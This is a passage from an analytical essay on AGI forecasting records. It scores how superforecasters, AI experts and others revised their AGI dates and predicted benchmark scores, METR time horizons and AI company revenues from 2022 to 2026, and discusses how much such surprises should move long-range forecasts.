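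Kokotajlo's record looks more like over-reaction. Assuming a constant yearly chance, his published medians imply that his probability of AGI by the end of 2027 fell from about 56% in January 2025 to 24% a year later. It was 23% in August 2026, and in November he and his colleagues gave between 35% and 65%. Even if his own figure was 35%, his movement comes to about 0.12, while his uncertainty fell by only about 0.02. A higher figure would widen the gap. But one forecaster and one target date are very little evidence, and METR's report really was surprising.

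### Was the reversal of 2025 an over-reaction?

Later findings can be used to check the arguments behind the 2025 reversal. According to a January 2026 account by 80,000 Hours, many in the industry had hoped that training models on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, would also make them better at messier work. It helped much less than they hoped, and the new models still couldn't reliably book a flight. More than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement seemed to come from giving them longer to think, which costs money on every question and can't be increased tenfold again without far more chips. By one estimate, the training method was a millionth as efficient as ordinary pretraining.

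By July, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin had partly withdrawn the argument about thinking time. An analysis by Redwood Research had found that AI's cost on METR's tasks had stayed at around 3% of what a human would cost, because models were thinking longer mainly about bigger tasks. He also pointed to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks. It had been rising two to three times as fast since September 2024 as before, without a dip in 2025 to match the change in mood. He had brought his own AGI forecast forward by about a year. He still thought AI's failure to generalise to messy work was a good reason for later dates.

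The reversal may have been justified even though the index kept rising. Someone who expected reasoning models to bring even faster progress was right to move their date later when the trend merely continued, as Greenblatt did after GPT-5. The stronger reason to suspect over-reaction is that the mood changed again within weeks of the January account, after programmers had spent the winter holidays using Claude Code. 80,000 Hours added in February that the swing towards calm had probably gone too far, and that the swing back was probably going too far as well.

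On Metaculus, the reversal lowered the chance of AGI by mid-2040 only modestly, from 74% to 67%. People may have talked as if AGI had gone from imminent to remote and back, while the typical forecaster changed their estimate by only a few percentage points.

The longer record suggests under-reaction, especially by the researchers. Their date for AI being able to do every task barely changed between 2016 and 2022, which meant giving AI a somewhat higher chance each year, and then moved 13 years earlier. If they had taken the language models of 2020 to 2022 more seriously, they would have had less to revise after ChatGPT. But their date for AI being able to do every occupation moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier, which looks more like noise in a very distant forecast than steady caution.

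Forecasts of near-term progress can also be checked against known outcomes. The speed-up that surprised Lifland and colleagues in November is weak evidence of bias by itself, because events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns a 4% chance still happen about once in 25 times. Todd's review is stronger evidence, since it found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public all expected too little progress over the same 18 months. But those errors weren't independent either. If AI progress was unusually fast in that period, everyone who made a sensible forecast would have underestimated it.

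## What happened to the near-term forecasts

The groups that forecast AGI dates also forecast exam scores, contest results and company revenues. Many of those questions have resolved and can be scored, unlike a forecast of AGI by 2050. If AI progressed faster than the forecasters expected, they had some reason to move their AGI dates earlier. If progress still outpaced their expectations after they did so, they probably hadn't revised their forecasts enough, at least for the next few years.

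### The tournament's questions from 2022

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which isn't statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

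Both groups expected too little of AI, and the superforecasters expected the least. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what AI systems went on to achieve, according to the Forecasting Research Institute:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
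| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad row is a little unfair to the forecasters. They had to predict the year AI would win gold, so the question could be among the resolved ones only if AI won early. Without that row, the averages are 12% and 30%, which is still poor.

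The superforecasters did this badly on AI but still tied overall because the same caution helped them elsewhere. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, but the superforecasters were less so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the 38 questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, where expecting little change works well, though it didn't work for language models.

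One rough way to estimate how much these results should have moved AGI dates is to treat the two groups' forecasts as rival theories of AI progress. The MMLU result was 3.5 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Multiplying the ratios for the three benchmarks with fixed dates gives about 17, but that assumes the results are independent, and the same few language models did well on all three. An observer who gave both groups equal weight in October 2022 would have put a 33% probability on Nick Bostrom affirming by 2050 that AGI exists. Favouring the experts by 3.5 to 1 raises this to 40%, and favouring them by 17 to 1 raises it to 44%, so the odds rise by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6.

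That range is too low in one respect, because the observer can only choose between two groups that both expected slower progress than occurred. It may be too high in another, because it assumes that people who forecast benchmarks well also forecast AGI well. The institute found no correlation between short-run accuracy and participants' views on long-run risks, but it measured accuracy across all 38 questions, including some on topics other than AI, such as hydrogen.

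*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment that gave an earlier warning than the XPT. From 2021 onwards, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores, and experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on MATH and other tests. By the second year machine-learning researchers had improved, while superforecasters on the Hypermind platform still forecast too low. The Metaculus crowd was among the best calibrated.

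Metaculus also did respectably in its own tournament on AI progress. Open Philanthropy checked where each true answer fell within the community's forecast distribution. If a crowd has no bias towards fast or slow progress, the answers should be spread evenly across the percentiles. A statistical test could not distinguish the actual pattern from an even one. This counts against the idea that every forecaster was bound to underestimate AI, though it doesn't prove good calibration.

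### Milestones that had already happened

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI researchers with what AI had done by 2023. In 2022 the median respondent expected AI to write simple Python programs, such as the sorting algorithm quicksort, by 2025, but AI had already done so in 2021. The median respondent also expected an AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although an AI had beaten a former champion in 2019.

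Perhaps respondents assumed that nobody would ask about things that already existed. We can test that explanation with ChatGPT, because it came out three months after the survey closed. Alexander's judges ruled that it met five more milestones, which respondents had predicted were between four and ten years away.

Alexander counts nine milestones that came earlier than the 2022 forecasts and none that came later. None could have been late by 2023, because the earliest median date for any of the 32 milestones was 2024. The early arrivals are more informative, because respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Calibrated forecasters would expect about three such surprises among 32 milestones.

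The 2016 survey had looked much better. Six milestones came early and six came late, and high-school essays arrived in the predicted year. Alexander suspects that respondents in both years were mostly naming a delay that sounded reasonable. Over the six years between surveys, the median milestone date slipped by three years. Someone who always says "about five years" will look accurate or inaccurate depending on when the milestone arrives. If Alexander is right, these forecasts contained less information about AI than they seemed to, and so did the AGI dates in the same questionnaires.

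### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters who already expected early AGI did considerably better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, which had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. They weren't an elite group, although Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford both took part, finishing third and fourteenth. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes:

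| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The software forecast was too high. Some respondents had argued that AI companies were training specifically for that benchmark and that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Both arguments still sound right. The cybersecurity forecast was 20 points too low, partly because respondents thought companies would be reluctant to advertise a model's hacking skills.

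Revenue was the largest miss. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains some of the gap. But tripling the correct base of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold.

Benchmark results in 2025 therefore gave these forecasters little reason to move their AGI dates either way. They disappointed only those who had expected even faster progress. In August, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5 could do tasks of only 25 minutes with 80% reliability. The commenter β-redex took this as strong evidence against the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*, which reached four hours by the end of the year, and doubted that any model would get there in time. No model did, but by the following May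 METR had measured one at just over three hours, so the curve was too fast by months rather than years.

### The time horizon in 2026

When LEAP's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. Panelists forecast what it would be at the end of the year, and the medians were 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, while the survey was still underway, METR posted a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With almost eight months of the year left, that was already above the public's median and only 24 minutes below the superforecasters'.

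The median superforecaster expected the time horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.5 hours in 8.4 months, which is about 1.2 doublings, or one about every seven months. That matches METR's original long-run estimate. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's revised figures, puts the newer rate at tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach about 7.5 hours by the end of December.

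These superforecasters were more inclined than their 2022 counterparts to expect AGI by mid-century, but they still expected the next eight months to follow the old trend. This is the clearest sign that their view of near-term progress had not caught up. They may have had reasons to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* also predicts one in 2026 or 2027, once companies can no longer expand reinforcement learning so cheaply.

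METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is still doubling every 3.6 months. If the working-week figure is METR's usual 50% horizon, it can't be compared directly with LEAP's 80% forecasts, but it is about 17 times GPT-5's figure from 15 months earlier.

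These measurements are uncertain. METR (2026) estimated in March that errors in its human completion times might be inflating the best models' 50% horizons, and that a correction could lower them by around 30%, with a range of 0 to 60%. With the horizon doubling every 3.6 months, though, a 30% cut would set the trend back by less than two months, and a 60% cut by only about five.

The unevenness of the time-horizon scale matters more. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who measured the trend while models were moving through the 2-to-30-minute range could easily overestimate later progress.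 But the rise from GPT-5's 25 minutes to Mythos's three hours was almost entirely above that range.

LEAP's dates for AI beating the human baseline on ForecastBench, 2028 from superforecasters and 2030 from experts, also look too late. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched superforecasters, though not beaten them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes how much this result matters, arguing that some of the benchmark's questions about real-world events, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are closer to database questions than to what decision-makers ask.

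### Todd's scoring of 18 months

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd reviewed the AI forecasts of the previous year and a half, including his own. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were the only group that had mostly been too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd suggests that anyone who expected what the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

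Some forecasts were much too low. In August 2025 Todd forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most LEAP panelists expected. AI reached 40% in December 2025 and 94% in September 2026. Before LEAP began, the AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025, so a self-selected group with early AGI dates predicted this benchmark better than a carefully chosen panel. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

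AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted something similar in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd's method is informal. He compares survey medians with remarks by executives and figures from one of his own articles, with no common scoring rule, and the groups mostly didn't answer the same questions. The timing also introduces a bias, because in October a forecast of the best score by the end of December can be proved too low but not too high. Todd says his own revenue forecast of $225 billion may be too high, but nobody will know until the year is over. The measures also tend to move together. A few strong models can exceed forecasts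 in mathematics, programming and revenue at once, so ten misses may amount to two or three independent ones.

I don't expect any of this to reverse the direction of his finding, because the gaps are so large and the XPT study, which mostly used fixed closing dates, had results in the same direction. The ranking of the groups is less certain.

In LEAP's spring survey, the superforecasters expected slightly faster growth in the time horizon than the experts did. Although forecasters underestimated some kinds of progress, most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

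### What a surprise should do to an AGI date

Such misses are a reason to revise an AGI date, because the date depends partly on how fast the forecaster thinks AI is improving. And if a forecaster keeps erring in the same direction, the habits behind those errors have probably affected the long-range forecast too. *METR Time Horizons* goes further and treats tenfold yearly growth in the time horizon as suggesting a median of three years to AGI.

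Sceptics reply that benchmarks cover the part of the job that is easiest to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning, which has driven the gains in mathematics and code, is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction. METR's November update included some such tasks. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

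Both sides can be reasoning correctly. Take two invented forecasters who each give AGI by 2040 a 50% chance and each give some startling benchmark score a 10% chance:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the score if AGI comes by 2040 | 18% | 11% |
| Chance of the score if it doesn't | 2% | 9% |
| Chance of AGI by 2040 after seeing the score | 90% | 55% |

The score surprises A and B equally, so a study of forecast accuracy would give them identical marks. But A's odds of early AGI rise ninefold, because A thought the score would hardly ever happen without early AGI. B's odds rise by a factor of only 1.2, because B thought the score only slightly more likely with early AGI than without it.

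Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031 at the time, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued publicly that AGI is decades away. They expected similar benchmark scores but disagreed about how much would remain to be done once AI beat the benchmarks. If Lifland adds three years for that remaining work and Erdil adds 25 (invented numbers), then learning that AI will beat the benchmarks two years sooner brings both dates forward by two years, which is a big change for Lifland and a small one for Erdil. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later.

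In the 2023 debate between AI-risk skeptics and concerned experts, the skeptics expected humans to stay in charge for centuries longer than the concerned experts did. Yet the skeptics thought AI was twice as likely to solve a famous open mathematics problem by 2030. AI has now solved one, so the skeptics' forecast was better on that question.

Forecasters also focus on different obstacles. Vox's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) describes a conversation between François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Both had followed the same year of progress, but Chollet had moved to earlier dates because models were getting better at recalling and applying what they had learned, while Patel had moved to later ones because he saw no easy way for models to learn on the job as people do.

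Other forecasters attribute the delay to factors outside the models. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one superforecaster compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, much as companies introduce self-driving cars one city and one regulator at a time. Such delays matter for definitions of AGI that require economic transformation, but much less for a definition like LEAP's, which depends on what a commercially available system can do. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn that readers who warmed to their view out of disappointment with GPT-5 may have misunderstood it.

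Sceptics who dismiss the test scores as narrow should find revenue harder to dismiss, because customers pay for work they find useful, messy or not. Both the AI Digest's respondents and LEAP's superforecasters underestimated how much customers would pay. The lack of a visible effect on GDP still supports some caution.

By this standard, the superforecasters' long-range revision looks reasonable. Their odds of AGI by mid-century roughly tripled between 2022 and spring 2026, about twice the increase that the XPT's benchmark results would justify in the rough calculation above. Their near-term forecasts are harder to defend, since that spring they were still assuming slower progress than METR's newer measurements had already shown. The XPT's next batch of questions resolves in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1%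 chance.
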